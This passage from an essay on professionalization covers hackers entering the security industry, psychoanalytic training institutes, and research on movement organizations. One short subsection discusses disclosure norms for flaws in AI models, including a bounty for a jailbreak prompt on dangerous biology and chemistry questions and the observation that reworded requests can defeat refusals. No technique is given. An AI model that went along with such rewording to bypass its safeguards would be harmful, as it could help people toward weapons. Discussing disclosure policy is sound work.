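Much of the old culture survived in a milder form. Hackers still meet every year at DEF CON in Las Vegas, although Jason Haddix, interviewed in HackerOne's *Hacker AFK*, thought it became "a touch softer" once people could get security jobs. Mudge kept his handle at @stake. Cris Thomas went on to work for IBM, but people still usually call him by his handle, Space Rogue. He told an interviewer, in an article reposted by CISO2CISO, that he considers himself a hacker, not a researcher. Handles no longer conceal people's identities, though, because employers want to know whom they are hiring.

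Employers had to judge whether hackers were trustworthy as well as skilled. An exploit shows that a person can break into a system, but not that they will stop when asked or keep a client's secrets. Certificates such as the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional) partly address this concern, because holders must agree to a code of ethics and can lose the certificate for breaking it. Michael Calce, who attacked Yahoo and other large websites as a teenager, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Rehabilitating Black Hats* that banks worry a great deal about who tests their systems. He had to start with smaller companies and work his way up.

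These certificates have never controlled entry to the field as a medical licence does. The security executive Jeremiah Grossman told Krebs on Security (2012) that he hired people all the time and had never cared about certificates. Defenders of self-taught hackers also say that courses teach known techniques, while a good hacker finds flaws nobody has thought of. If an examination could cover the whole skill, employers could probably make much of the work routine, which is the danger Wilensky described.

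Leonie Tanczer, a lecturer at University College London, interviewed people in the computing and security industries about which hackers they accepted. The interviewees sorted hackers into an in-group and an out-group according to identity, practices and behaviour. Tanczer compares the moral standing of hackers to a Möbius strip, a twisted band whose two apparent sides are a single surface. The same technique may be a crime or a paid service depending on whether the system's owner has agreed to it, which gives a lot of power to the people who give permission.

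### Reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers have begun to propose the same rules for artificial intelligence. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks AI companies to accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not only security bugs, and to promise not to punish people who test their systems in good faith. It also proposes a standard report form and a shared centre to pass reports on, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on others. Clear channels matter for ordinary software too, because people want to report serious problems but may hold back when they do not know where to send them, according to Help Net Security's *What motivates hackers and what makes them walk away*.

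AI companies have also adopted bounties. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense when a flaw could help someone make a weapon, but the agreement also removes the threat of publication that made coordinated disclosure work.

The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can often fix a software vulnerability by changing a few lines of code, but nobody can point to the lines that make a language model give a harmful answer, and a model trained to refuse a request may still comply when the request is reworded. A company could therefore try hard and still have no real fix by a 90-day deadline. People also disagree more about what counts as a flaw in a model. An outsider's freedom to publish may matter more for AI than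 it did for Windows, because many of the people best able to find flaws in models work for the frontier laboratories.

### What happened to the hackers' curiosity, dissent and aims

The L0pht's members had worked on whatever interested them, but lost most of that freedom when clients began paying for their time. They also grew somewhat less close, as Kingpin's regret about Space Rogue shows. The founding culture survived better at conferences and in bug bounties, where people could still choose their own targets, at least from those a company had approved.

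Hackers had criticized software companies freely when those companies were not their clients. Goerzen and Coleman conclude that many of them "lost their oppositional edge" after entering the industry. Geer's case supports this, but coordinated disclosure also made public criticism a normal part of security work, as long as the finder first gave the company a fair chance to respond. Dissenting bioethicists and government scientists had no such practice to rely on.

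It is harder to judge whether hackers drifted from their mission, because many of them never had one beyond curiosity. Those who wanted safer software got part of what they wanted. The move from full to coordinated disclosure looks like a change of tactics, since the aim was still to get flaws repaired and companies had started repairing them. But the software makers' incentives, which the L0pht had complained about at the 1998 hearing, changed much less. The National Security Archive's *Cybersecurity* (2019) found that manufacturers of Internet-connected devices were still neglecting security, and that many of the basic questions from the hearing had no meaningful answers.

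The profession had also come to define security rather narrowly. In a 2019 speech to academic security experts, Alex Stamos, who had worked at @stake and later run security at Facebook, showed a triangle. Its small tip represented the technical flaws they had spent their careers on, and its large base represented the harm people do by using products as designed, such as harassing a former partner. Stamos said that the vast majority of people hurt by technology were suffering this second kind of harm, and that experts like him were poorly prepared to help them.

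## How psychoanalysts kept control through training

Psychoanalysis is both a theory of the unconscious mind and a treatment in which patients say whatever comes to mind and the analyst interprets it. Psychoanalysts made their credential much harder to avoid than the security certificate, which hackers could do without if they found an employer who did not care about it. From the 1920s, people who wanted recognition as analysts increasingly had to undergo analysis themselves, with a senior analyst whom a training institute had approved. Analysts soon had private practices, formal training and an international association, but they remained as inward-looking as the circle that had started the movement, and in some ways more so.

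### Freud's circle and the secret committee

The first psychoanalysts learned from Sigmund Freud in Vienna, mostly by talking to him and to each other. *All Psychoanalysis is Local* (Kirsner, 2012) describes their societies as scientific clubs without schools or curricula. Freud analysed some of his students, occasionally for only a few weeks, and talked with them about their patients, their papers and the politics of the group. He recommended analysis because it helped students notice their blind spots, but he did not think it should be compulsory.

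Freud was stricter about who could use the name "psychoanalysis". In 1910 he and his colleagues founded the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA), because he feared people would abuse psychoanalysis once it became popular. He wanted a headquarters that could declare what was not psychoanalysis. His close colleague Sándor Ferenczi proposed making Carl Jung president for life, with the power to vet every member's papers and talks. The members argued so bitterly that they had to put off the discussion until the next day.

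By 1912 Alfred Adler and Wilhelm Stekel had left the movement and Freud was falling out with Jung. Adler thought feelings of inferiority drove people more than sexuality did, and Jung was broadening Freud's idea of libido, or sexual energy, to cover all mental energy. Ernest Jones, a British follower, suggested that a few trustworthy analysts form an "Old Guard" around Freud. Freud replied at once that the idea of "a secret council" had seized his imagination. He gave gold rings to its five members, who were Jones, Ferenczi, Karl Abraham, Otto Rank and Hanns Sachs.

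Jung soon left too. Analysts often explained such departures by diagnosing the person who had left. *The unconscious sibling rivalry in psychoanalytic institutions* (2025) gives examples from their letters, including one in which an analyst attributed Jung's idea of libido to anal erotism. Rank and Ferenczi later developed ideas of their own and received similar diagnoses, although Freud had given both of them rings as a sign of trust.

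Freud had some reason to be defensive. Psychoanalysis had many opponents, and he thought it would fall victim to anti-Semitism if only Jews practised it. The University of Vienna had blocked his career, so he set up institutes outside the universities. There, analysts could teach a subject that universities excluded, but their students had no outside professors or examiners to appeal to.

### The training system that spread from Berlin

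In 1920 analysts opened a clinic in Berlin that became a centre for training. Analysts in Vienna wanted to apply psychoanalysis to education and many kinds of therapy, while those in Berlin tended to treat it as a medical specialty. The Berlin approach won, and institutes in other countries adopted its three kinds of training:

- In the training analysis, the candidate is the patient of a training analyst, a senior analyst whom the institute has appointed to this role.
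- In supervised cases, the candidate treats patients and regularly discusses the work with an experienced analyst.
- In seminars, the candidate studies theory and technique.

Analysts came to regard the training analysis as the most important part of training, and it grew much longer than the analyses Freud had given his students. The IPA's training commission vetted institutes around the world. In the United States, an institute could appoint someone as a training analyst only after they had worked mainly as a practising analyst for at least five years, which excluded most people who concentrated on teaching or research.

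Institutes sometimes tightened the rules for reasons other than education. The New York Psychoanalytic Society first made a personal analysis compulsory for future trainees in 1937, when analysts fleeing the Nazis were arriving from Europe. Kirsner reports that the Americans feared a European takeover. Some of the newcomers were training analysts who had never been analyzed themselves.

### How training reproduces a school of thought

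An institute can pass on its theories without ordering anyone to believe them. The process works roughly like this:

1. The institute admits a candidate, who must then enter analysis with one of its training analysts. An outside analyst does not count.
2. The candidate develops strong feelings about the analyst that repeat earlier feelings about parents and other important people. Analysts call this transference and make use of it in treatment. It can also make the analyst's theories more attractive.
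3. If the candidate objects to a theory, the analyst can interpret the objection as resistance, a defence against an unwelcome truth. The historian John Kerr warned that analysts could treat a legitimate protest as a child's rebellion against a father. Sometimes the interpretation may be correct, but the candidate has nobody independent to ask.
4. In some institutes, the training analyst reported on the candidate to the people who decided who would graduate. Others ended this practice, but the analyst was still a senior member of the faculty.
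5. New graduates usually go into private practice without a salary. They depend on senior colleagues to send them patients, so open disagreement can cost them money.
6. The institute chooses some graduates as training analysts, and they analyse the next candidates.

Even qualified analysts can be accused of needing more analysis. McClean (2020), in *The Intolerance of Diversity in Psychoanalytic Institutes*, points out that every analyst is "insufficiently analysed" in some respect, so nobody can disprove the accusation. AI safety forums and training programmes also let insiders select newcomers, but the newcomers do not go into analysis with the people who select them.

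After about two years of analysis, candidates in London could choose between a course in the approach of Anna Freud, Freud's daughter, and one in that of her rival Melanie Klein, who had her own theory of the infant mind. Anna Freud said they always chose the course that matched their analyst's views, mostly because they identified with the analyst. Some candidates may have picked an analyst whose ideas they already liked, so her example does not prove that the analysis changed their minds. But it explains why the two groups fought so hard in the 1940s over who could teach. Kirsner notes that Germany had no Kleinians after the Second World War because it had no Kleinian training analysts.

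### Kirsner's study of four institutes

Kirsner studied the psychoanalytic institutes in New York, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles for *Unfree Associations*, which began as his 1998 thesis. As he describes in *Life Among the Analysts*, he interviewed more than 150 analysts, many of them repeatedly over several years, and transcribed about a million words. Individual analysts talked freely, but their institutes were reluctant to release documents.

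The institutes differed in structure and history. New York's was the oldest and for decades the most prestigious, and many others copied it. Boston's split in the 1970s. A board of non-analysts oversaw Chicago's institute, and a powerful director ran it for most of its history. Disputes at the Los Angeles institute, partly over Klein's ideas, were so bitter that the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsaA) nearly closed it.

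Kirsner found much the same behaviour in medical and non-medical institutes and under very different theories, though he had expected to find that medical control had made these institutes closed. In all four cities, the fights were repeatedly about who could become a training analyst. Jacob Arlow, an analyst who reviewed American training, said in 1972 that this question caused most of the conflicts. Nearly twenty years earlier, APsaA's president complained that its members were calling each other "orthodox" and "deviant", words he thought belonged to religions and fanatical political movements.

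Kirsner attributes these conflicts to the gap between what institutes claimed to know and what they could demonstrate. Analysts had no agreed definitions of their main concepts and no agreed way to measure results. Institutes still had to decide who was qualified, and they relied on what Kirsner calls "anointment". Training analysts seemed to pass on special knowledge received from their own analysts, in a line that might lead back to Freud. Analysts had no test comparable to the exploits that hackers could run to settle an argument.

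Interviews were a good way to learn what institutes had kept out of the public record. But many of the people Kirsner interviewed had taken part in the fights and were recalling them years later. He also did not systematically compare institutes with university departments, where academics feud too. Analysts in high office had made similar complaints decades earlier, so his main finding probably does not rest only on the accounts of disappointed people. His claim that training stifled creativity is harder to test. He points out that the early analysts produced more new ideas even though there were far fewer of them, but the pioneers of any field may have an advantage because the first discoveries have not yet been made.

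### What Kernberg and Eisold added

The most prominent critic of the system, Otto Kernberg, was also one of its leaders. He was president of the IPA when Kirsner was finishing his study. In 1986 Kernberg wrote that institutes often taught "in an atmosphere of indoctrination". He thought they resembled a cross between a seminary and a trade school, and should have been closer to an art academy and a university. He attributed the problem to candidates, their analysts and their teachers all belonging to one small institution. The intense feelings from each analysis spread into seminars, committees and friendships, which he compared to radioactive fallout. He later published a sarcastically titled paper, *Thirty Methods To Destroy The Creativity Of Psychoanalytic Candidates* (1996). In 2011 he added that institutes treated research as a threat because researchers have to question what their teachers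 told them.

Kenneth Eisold, an analyst who also consulted for organizations, was more sympathetic to the people involved. In a 1994 paper that McClean summarizes, he argued that intolerance protected analysts from anxiety. They work alone, relying only on their own minds, and can never be sure they have understood a patient. A firm theory and a group that shares it make this easier to bear. Analysts also worry about their standing with the colleagues who send them patients, and about whether other professions and the public respect their work.

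Separating the candidate's treatment from the institute should help a great deal if Kernberg is right. But if Eisold is right, analysts would still be lonely and uncertain afterward, and might divide over something else. New York's history lends Eisold some support. One faction there sought authority by joining mainstream medicine, refugees from Europe relied on their connection to Freud, and a third group wanted to explore new ideas. All three groups worried about the standing of psychoanalysis, and they ended up in separate institutes.

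### The rule that only physicians could train

Freud thought people without medical degrees could make good analysts. According to Hughes in *United States*, he wanted analysts to study psychology, sociology and the history of civilization as well as biology. American analysts disagreed. In the 1920s the New York society rejected people without medical training who had trained as analysts in Europe and returned. In 1938 APsaA limited new members to physicians who had completed a residency in psychiatry.

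That year APsaA also announced that it would no longer take part in the IPA's training commission. Fishkin and Mosher explain in *The Story of American Independence* that after the war the IPA let APsaA set its own training standards and agreed not to recognize any other training body in the United States. Psychologists could still start institutes without this recognition. Theodor Reik, one of Freud's protégés, and Reuben Fine founded the first American institute for non-physicians in 1948, and Fine then helped establish several more. A history by CPPNJ (2023), a New Jersey training institute, quotes one person's opinion that Fine considered other institutes less dedicated to Freud and wanted to keep control of the teaching. If so, Fine had much the same reason for controlling training as the medical institutes that excluded him.

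In March 1985, four psychologists sued APsaA, the IPA and affiliated groups under federal antitrust law. Bryant Welch, the lead plaintiff, recalls in *The Lawsuit* that APsaA defended its policy on grounds of academic freedom, but its own documents mentioned "unwanted economic competition". The judge saw "more than a hint of economic motive". Many doctors may have sincerely believed that analysts needed medical training, but they also earned more if psychologists could not compete with them.

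APsaA's lawyers then claimed that nearly 40 percent of its candidates were already non-physicians. Welch was furious, because this had not been true when he filed the suit. Then he realized he could use the claim, and proposed that APsaA promise not to go back on it. Under the 1988 settlement, APsaA promised to keep training non-physicians, let its members teach elsewhere, and pay about $650,000 in legal fees. The IPA agreed to admit psychologists' institutes. In July 1991, more than 80 percent of APsaA voted to let non-physicians with the highest degree in their field train without a special waiver, according to a blog post by kellychang2713 (2023) that draws on a history by a former IPA president.

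In 2019 APsaA apologized for its old policy. Lee Jaffe, APsaA's first psychologist president, wrote in *APsaA Apology to Non Medical Psychoanalysts* (Jaffe, 2019) that the policy had been wrong and had kept some people from ever becoming analysts. An institute had at first refused to train Jaffe himself. The lawsuit let many more people enter the profession, but they still needed a training analyst.

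### Reform of the training-analyst system

Kirsner proposed abolishing the position of training analyst. Candidates would choose their own analyst, who would have no say in their progress, and institutes would judge candidates by their seminar work and supervised cases. This would keep personal analysis while removing much of the analyst's power over a candidate's career.

APsaA adopted a more limited reform. For about seventy years, its Board on Professional Standards had set rules for how often analysts saw patients, how members proved their competence and how institutes appointed training analysts. Members had fought over these rules for much of that time, and APsaA planned to close the board in June 2017. The board's last officers, Rao and Powell, explained in *From the Board on Professional Standards* that institutes could then choose between standards. Seven had already joined a new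 external body that kept the board's rules. Others could use the IPA's rules, which required two supervised cases instead of three and no outside approval of training analysts.

The reform reduced APsaA's central control but gave more responsibility to local institutes, where Kirsner had found the problem. Candidates in open-minded institutes might benefit, but those in closed ones could have fewer people to turn to.

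### What can be said for the system

The best defence of the training analysis is that analysts use their own reactions to understand their patients. An analyst who becomes irritated may be responding to something the patient is doing, or may simply be reminded of a brother. Being a patient might teach candidates to recognize such habits in themselves, which books cannot do. It also shows them what they will be asking of others. These are good reasons for candidates to have an analysis, but not for the institute to choose the analyst.

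Central control also gave patients some protection from untrained people who called themselves analysts, and Kirsner concedes that psychoanalysis would not have spread so widely or so quickly without a strong organization.

Splits gave new theories a place to develop. The German-born analyst Karen Horney broke with the New York institute and started her own. Her institute then demoted Erich Fromm, who left and in 1943 formed another training centre with Clara Thompson, Harry Stack Sullivan and Frieda Fromm-Reichmann, as APsaA's *William Alanson White Institute* recounts. They taught interpersonal psychoanalysis, which focuses more on relationships than on the instincts Freud had emphasized. APsaA eventually accepted the White Institute as an affiliate and let it keep holding three sessions a week instead of four or five. Psychoanalysis as a whole thus became more varied, even though each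 institute might tolerate little variety. The new theories were valuable, but the analysts who developed them might have had less trouble doing so if they had been able to stay in their original institutes.

### Why psychoanalysis declined

According to Kirsner, analysts chaired half of the psychiatry departments in the United States until the late 1960s. Institutes were already strict during those years, so their training system alone cannot explain the later decline.

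Several outside changes hurt analysts. Psychiatrists increasingly treated mental illness with drugs, and rival therapies took less time. Kirsner put the cost of four or five weekly sessions of analysis in the late 1990s at around $500. Health insurers often allowed only a few sessions and expected therapists to justify any more. In the 1980s a patient named Osheroff sued a psychiatric hospital, Chestnut Lodge, for treating his severe depression with psychotherapy and no drugs. The case was settled, but it became a warning to psychiatrists who relied only on psychotherapy.

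The institutes' own failings left analysts badly prepared when insurers asked for proof that the treatment worked and patients asked for something cheaper. *The Self-Destructiveness of Psychoanalysis* blames analysts' organizations for not producing that evidence or testing whether their training produced competent analysts. Institutes also tended to regard shorter forms of psychoanalytic therapy as second-rate, and left much of their development to university researchers.

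Kirsner acknowledges the outside causes but does not think they were the main ones. The timing suggests that the outside causes probably started the decline and that the institutes made it worse. It is hard to be more precise because most countries had similar institutes, so there are few places to see how differently trained analysts would have coped.

APsaA's membership fell less than its loss of influence might suggest. *A Humbler Psychoanalysis*, a newspaper article from some years after the settlement, reposted by the Media Awareness Project, put membership at 3,200. APsaA's *Exec Council minutes 1 19 17* (2017) recorded 2,977 members, but more than a third were in the senior and life category. In the previous year, APsaA had gained 95 new active members, while 48 members had died and 96 had resigned.

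### What became of Freud's circle and its aims

Psychoanalysts turned the founders' close ties into a qualification, whereas in most of the other movements professionalization loosened those ties or brought in people who did not share them. An analyst's standing could depend on who had analysed them, much as it had in Vienna, but rules and committees now enforced what had been a personal relationship. Freud went on teaching students in his own way after institutes existed, and he called the people who objected, a little ironically, "the authorities".

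Dissenters inside an institute risked losing patients and promotion, and their colleagues could explain their arguments as symptoms. Many left and started their own institutes, where they often appointed training analysts and repeated the process. The analyst Arnold Cooper, whom Kirsner quotes, called the result a "plurality of orthodoxies". But dissent from inside sometimes worked. Kirsner found that by the late 1990s the New York and Chicago institutes had become more open and democratic, and that Boston's institute got along well with the one that had broken away from it.

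The movement's original aim was wider than treating patients. When Freud defined psychoanalysis in 1923, he put the investigation of the mind first and treatment second, and in 1927 he said he wanted to be sure the therapy would not destroy the science. The movement drifted somewhat from that aim, partly because training analysts had high status and a steady supply of patients. Under the later American rules, someone who spent most of their time on investigation could hardly ever become a training analyst. Freud had wanted a headquarters that could say who was practising psychoanalysis, but he would probably have disliked the American rule on physicians and the long compulsory analyses.

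## What studies of many organizations find

A single movement can clearly show a mechanism at work, but researchers need samples that include ordinary, little-known groups to learn how common that mechanism is. Sociologists have collected such samples since the 1970s, partly to test a prediction that Max Weber and Robert Michels made early in the twentieth century.

### The iron law and its exceptions

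Weber expected a movement built around an inspiring leader to acquire offices, rules and salaries, because its followers would want it to outlast the leader. Michels's *Political Parties* (1911) focused on Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, because they believed in democracy and should have been the least likely to lose it. He argued that a large party needs full-time officials, who soon know more than the members and control the party's money and newspapers. Most members are busy and glad to leave the work to them. The officials come to depend on the party for their living, so they avoid risks that might destroy it. Michels called this tendency toward rule by officials the iron law of oligarchy.

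The prediction is that movements become bureaucratic, that a few leaders escape the members' control, and that these leaders grow conservative. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

The best-known reply began as an exam answer. In 1963, Roberta Ash, later Roberta Garner, took a seminar with Mayer Zald on how movement organizations change. Garner and Zald (2012), in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, recall that she considered herself lazy and chose the exam over a term paper. Zald read her answer and thought they could turn it into an article. They published it in 1966, arguing that an organization could also vanish, split, merge, become more radical or become more democratic. Which of these happened depended on several conditions:

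- **Public feeling.** As support for a cause rises or falls, groups change their goals and tactics to compete for the supporters who remain.
- **Demands on members.** A group that demands a lot of its members resists outside pressure better than one that anybody can join casually, but it is also more likely to split.
- **Goals.** A group with one specific goal may disband after reaching it, while a group with broad goals can find more to do. Groups that try to change individuals depend less on public opinion than groups that try to change society.
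- **Base of support.** A group that another organization created is less likely to survive success than one with supporters of its own.
- **Leaders' beliefs.** If the leaders are more radical than the members, apathy among the members makes the group more radical, because nobody holds the leaders back.

The last condition reverses Michels's argument, since it allows oligarchy without conservatism. It resembles the complaint that the Sierra Club's leaders took up causes that many members had not joined to support. Psychoanalytic institutes, with their long compulsory analyses and repeated splits, fit the condition about members.

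Zald and Ash's theory is harder to refute than Michels's because it allows so many outcomes. But it does tell researchers what to measure.

### Do paid staff make a movement tamer?

*Poor People's Movements* (1977), by Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, makes the strongest case against building organizations. It studies four American movements: the unemployed and the industrial workers of the 1930s, and the later civil rights and welfare rights movements. Poor people have little money or influence to bargain with, so in Piven and Cloward's view they win mainly through disruption such as strikes, sit-ins and riots. The chances for such disruption are rare and brief. Piven and Cloward argue that organizers waste them by recruiting members and writing constitutions, because officials make concessions to end the disorder and lose interest in the organization once the disorder stops.

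William Gamson found evidence for and against this argument in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which covered 53 American groups that challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. Groups that used disruptive tactics did comparatively well, as Piven and Cloward would expect. But so did bureaucratic groups, even though the argument implies that bureaucracy is a handicap.

To study what paid leaders do, Suzanne Staggenborg used documents and interviews to reconstruct the histories of thirteen groups in the American abortion-rights movement for an article published in 1988. *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list on movement organizations, summarizes her main distinction as one between the entrepreneurs who start these organizations and the professionals who stabilize them. The volunteers and part-time activists who started groups often ran them informally.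 The professional managers who came later introduced a division of labour, partly because they needed one to do their own jobs.

Formal structure helped the groups survive quiet periods and work in coalitions, since paid staff had time for meetings. In *The Pro-Choice Movement* (1995), Staggenborg argued that professional leaders and formal organizations helped keep the movement active after it won legal abortion in 1973. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences in the Online Abortion Rights and Antiabortion Movements* (2012) describes professionalization as helping movements survive but making their tactics less inventive, and contrasts this with the lone activists of the antiabortion movement. Staggenborg studied thirteen groups in one movement, which is too few to establish a general rule, but because she followed them over time, she could see that professionals usually joined existing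 groups rather than founding them.

A survey can cover many more groups, but only at one point in time. In *The Organizational Structure of Local Environmentalism*, Andrews and Edwards drew a random sample from a list of 738 environmental groups in North Carolina, which they had compiled from 27 sources. About 59 percent of the sampled groups took part in 2002 and 2003, each through an interview with one person, usually for an hour by telephone. Volunteers did all the work in 42 percent of the groups, 31 percent combined paid staff with volunteers, and 27 percent had only paid staff.

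Groups with staff worked more with government. On a 0-to-1 scale of state-level lobbying, volunteer groups averaged 0.24, mixed groups 0.39 and fully professional groups 0.46. Volunteer groups were more active in party politics, perhaps mostly because fewer of them had nonprofit tax status, which restricts partisan work. Nearly all the staffed groups had that status, compared with 62 percent of the volunteer groups.

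The survey's results on radicalism give Michels little support. Boycotts and direct-action protests were about equally rare in all three kinds of group. Volunteer groups were somewhat keener than mixed groups on deep ecology, the view that nature has value apart from its usefulness to people. But fully professional groups were keener than mixed groups on environmental justice, which holds that poor people and minorities suffer more from pollution and that policy should correct this. These results don't fit the idea that salaries steadily make groups more conservative, since the fully professional groups would then have been the most cautious.

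The claim that mixed groups are best at mobilizing people has limited support. On a five-point scale, mixed groups rated their own success at 3.80, volunteer groups at 3.65 and professional groups at 3.52. Even by a loose standard, only the gap between mixed and professional groups was statistically significant. Volunteer groups also rated their effect on regulation higher than mixed groups rated theirs. Andrews and Edwards relied on leaders' opinions of their own groups, so these differences may partly reflect how modest the leaders were.

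They found that fifteen groups that had used disruptive tactics, such as blocking roads, rated themselves as more successful than the others on every measure. These groups were also more likely to speak before state commissions or have members serving on them. So a group can both work with officials and confront them.

Dieter Rucht and Jochen Roose found a similar combination in Germany's environmental movement. In *Neither Decline nor Sclerosis* (2001), they examined national organizations and local groups in Berlin. The large organizations had become more professional, but local groups had not disappeared and environmentalists were still protesting. Rucht and Roose therefore disagreed both with critics who said the movement was dying and with those who said it was turning into a bureaucracy. In both countries, bureaucracy had grown in part of the movement without taking over the rest.

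These studies don't show what would have happened to the same groups without staff. A survey taken in one year misses groups that had already disbanded, and it cannot show whether a moderate professional group was once a radical volunteer one. Kleidman (1994) noted that earlier studies had reported three different effects of professionals on volunteer activism, only one of which was to erode it. Findings also differ because researchers look at different levels of an organization. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison list, Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman's 1989 study of the John Birch Society, a right-wing American group, found that members act locally while money is easier to raise nationally. Professionals can therefore strengthen a national office while doing nothing for the local chapters, or even annoying them.

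### Which groups survived

Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, followed up on the North Carolina groups several years later and found that 35 of 177 were no longer active in January 2010. Of the groups run by volunteers, 28 percent had become inactive, compared with 14 percent of those with paid staff.

That looks like a large advantage for staff, but it disappeared when Kim took account of other differences, such as the number of members, the budget and the tactics each group used. Groups were less likely to die if they had more members or dealt regularly with state and local institutions, and more likely to die if they took part in lawsuits. The last result fits the legal troubles of Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace, though groups already in serious fights may also be more likely to end up in lawsuits.

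Kim's adjustment for budget may hide part of what staff contribute. If a paid fundraiser brings in the money that keeps a group running, comparing groups with equal budgets leaves out the fundraiser's main achievement. But a group may hire a fundraiser because it already has money, in which case the unadjusted figures overstate what staff contribute. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

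Kim also analysed volunteer and staffed groups separately. Having more members seemed to help volunteer groups survive, while a larger budget seemed to help staffed groups. This is plausible, since a group with salaries to pay can fail even if it keeps its members. But only about fourteen staffed groups had died, and Kim was testing twelve possible influences at once, so the results might have changed if a few different groups had died.

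Earlier research on survival is no more consistent. Kim cites studies of poor people's organizations and of women's and racial-ethnic organizations that found no significant link between paid staff and survival. Among small peace groups at the end of the Cold War, moderately professional ones folded more often than volunteer-run ones. But women's organizations with professional staff held up well through the lean decades of the mid-twentieth century. Paying staff may help a group survive a slow loss of public interest but become a burden when its income falls suddenly.

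### What money changes

In *Channeling Black Insurgency*, a 1986 article, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert used the American civil rights movement to test critics' common assumption that foundation donors create tame organizations or buy off radical ones. They extended an existing series of newspaper data on protests and compared it with foundation grant records. The money mostly followed the protests, so it could not have started the movement. Most of it went to moderate organizations, as also stated in the University of Wisconsin–Madison list.

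Jenkins and Eckert called this effect channelling. Donors could shift the balance of the movement by helping existing moderates hire lawyers and staff, without having to persuade any radical to become moderate. A donor's influence is therefore easier to see across a whole movement than in any one group. Channelling also helped the civil rights movement, since professional organizations could defend its victories in court. Companies may have a similar channelling effect when they hire ethicists whose published views they like.

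The seven founders of the Flemish environmental federation Bond Beter Leefmilieu belonged to Belgium's political and business establishment, and in the 1970s the federation relied largely on company donations. But it became more critical of nuclear energy, and energy companies withdrew their support. The national federation broke up in 1979, partly for lack of money. Its Flemish branch survived and later became the Flemish government's main partner on environmental affairs.

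In *The Visible Hand of the State*, Fraussen uses this history to argue that dependence on government affects an organization's strategy most, its structure less and its mission least. He cites research on other nonprofits that found a similar pattern, in which changes in funding altered whom the nonprofits served and what they produced, but not their stated goals. His own evidence is thin, because he studied one organization, using its documents and two staff interviews. The pattern also isn't very reassuring, because an organization can drift from its mission in practice without changing its stated goals.

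Much of the evidence on professionalization comes from environmental groups, which may not be typical. Hadden and Bush, in *What's Different About the Environment?*, compared international environmental organizations with those in other fields. They found that environmental groups were no more institutionalized on average, but that money and connections were unusually concentrated in a few large ones. Findings about how a few large environmental groups dominate the rest may not apply to other fields.

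### Do radicals help moderates?

If donors and officials support moderates partly because they fear radicals, moderates lose some of that support when the radicals disappear. In 1984, Herbert Haines looked for this effect in the outside income of seven civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. He found that moderate groups received more outside money as other parts of the movement became more radical. But many other things changed in those years, and donors may have had other reasons to give.

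Experiments can isolate the effect of radical groups on support for moderate ones. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the second group was. When it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more, although the moderate group's description had not changed. They saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

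A British survey found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, so other news may have contributed.

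Other experiments seem to contradict these results. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, made people less supportive of the movement behind them. The results differ largely because the researchers measured different things. A person can dislike the people blocking the road, think worse of their movement and still prefer a moderate organization that did not take part. Moderates then gain only if the public can tell them apart from the extreme protesters, and opponents have good reason to make that difficult.

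These studies measure opinions, usually within minutes or weeks. They do not show that radicals change laws, and they leave out the direct pressure that protests like ACT UP's put on officials and companies.

### The six movements compared

The six histories can be compared with these findings on three outcomes. In the table, evidence is "strong" if documents or several independent accounts agree, "moderate" if it comes mainly from one researcher or from participants, and "weak" if the facts are sparse or people dispute what they mean.

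| Movement | Founding culture | Dissent | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Theologians lost standing, and public alarm about science faded from the field (strong) | Critics kept university posts but did not displace the four principles (moderate) | Patients gained protection, while questions about the purpose of technology lost ground (moderate) |
| Environmentalism | Volunteers kept power where the rules gave it to them (moderate) | Many critics left and founded new groups (strong) | Some groups changed only tactics, some drifted, and the Sierra Club widened its aims (weak) |
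| Atomic scientists | Secret advice largely replaced open debate, which survived in outside groups (strong) | Critics did best with another employer, and insiders risked their access (strong) | The main aim shrank from international control to a safer arms race (strong on the change, weak on its cause) |
| AIDS activism | The treatment activists left open meetings for a group with invited members (strong) | Disagreement continued, but more between groups than within them (moderate) | Better treatment remained the aim, while the treatment activists gave up much of the work on care and insurance (moderate) |
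| Hacking | Conferences and bug bounties preserved more of it than salaried jobs did (moderate) | Criticizing a client became risky, while reporting flaws became normal (moderate) | Companies repaired more flaws, but hackers had never agreed on a mission (weak) |
| Psychoanalysis | Personal ties to the founder's circle became a formal qualification (strong) | Critics risked their careers and often started rival institutes (strong) | Treatment gained on research into the mind (moderate) |

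Bureaucracy is the most dependable part of the Weber-Michels prediction. Every movement acquired formal organizations or, in the hackers' case, joined existing companies. Oligarchy was common but not universal. British Friends of the Earth, for example, gave local groups more power as it grew. Conservatism is the least dependable part of the prediction. The Treatment Action Group (TAG), for example, was still willing to anger both a drug company and its former allies.

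The people with the most access usually came to concentrate on questions their audience could act on, whether that audience was a commission, a president or a panel of researchers. The Sierra Club, with its wider agenda, is the main exception. Dissenters usually kept speaking out but lost their place in the organization whose decisions they wanted to change. The fate of the founding culture varied much more, since it nearly disappeared in bioethics but became part of compulsory training in psychoanalysis.

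Who pays explains part of this variation, especially when one client is hard to replace, as Microsoft was for @stake and the president was for his science advisers. A group with thousands of small donors can lose any one of them without much harm. Sometimes people other than the payer hold the power. Patients paid psychoanalysts, for example, but senior colleagues controlled many of the referrals.

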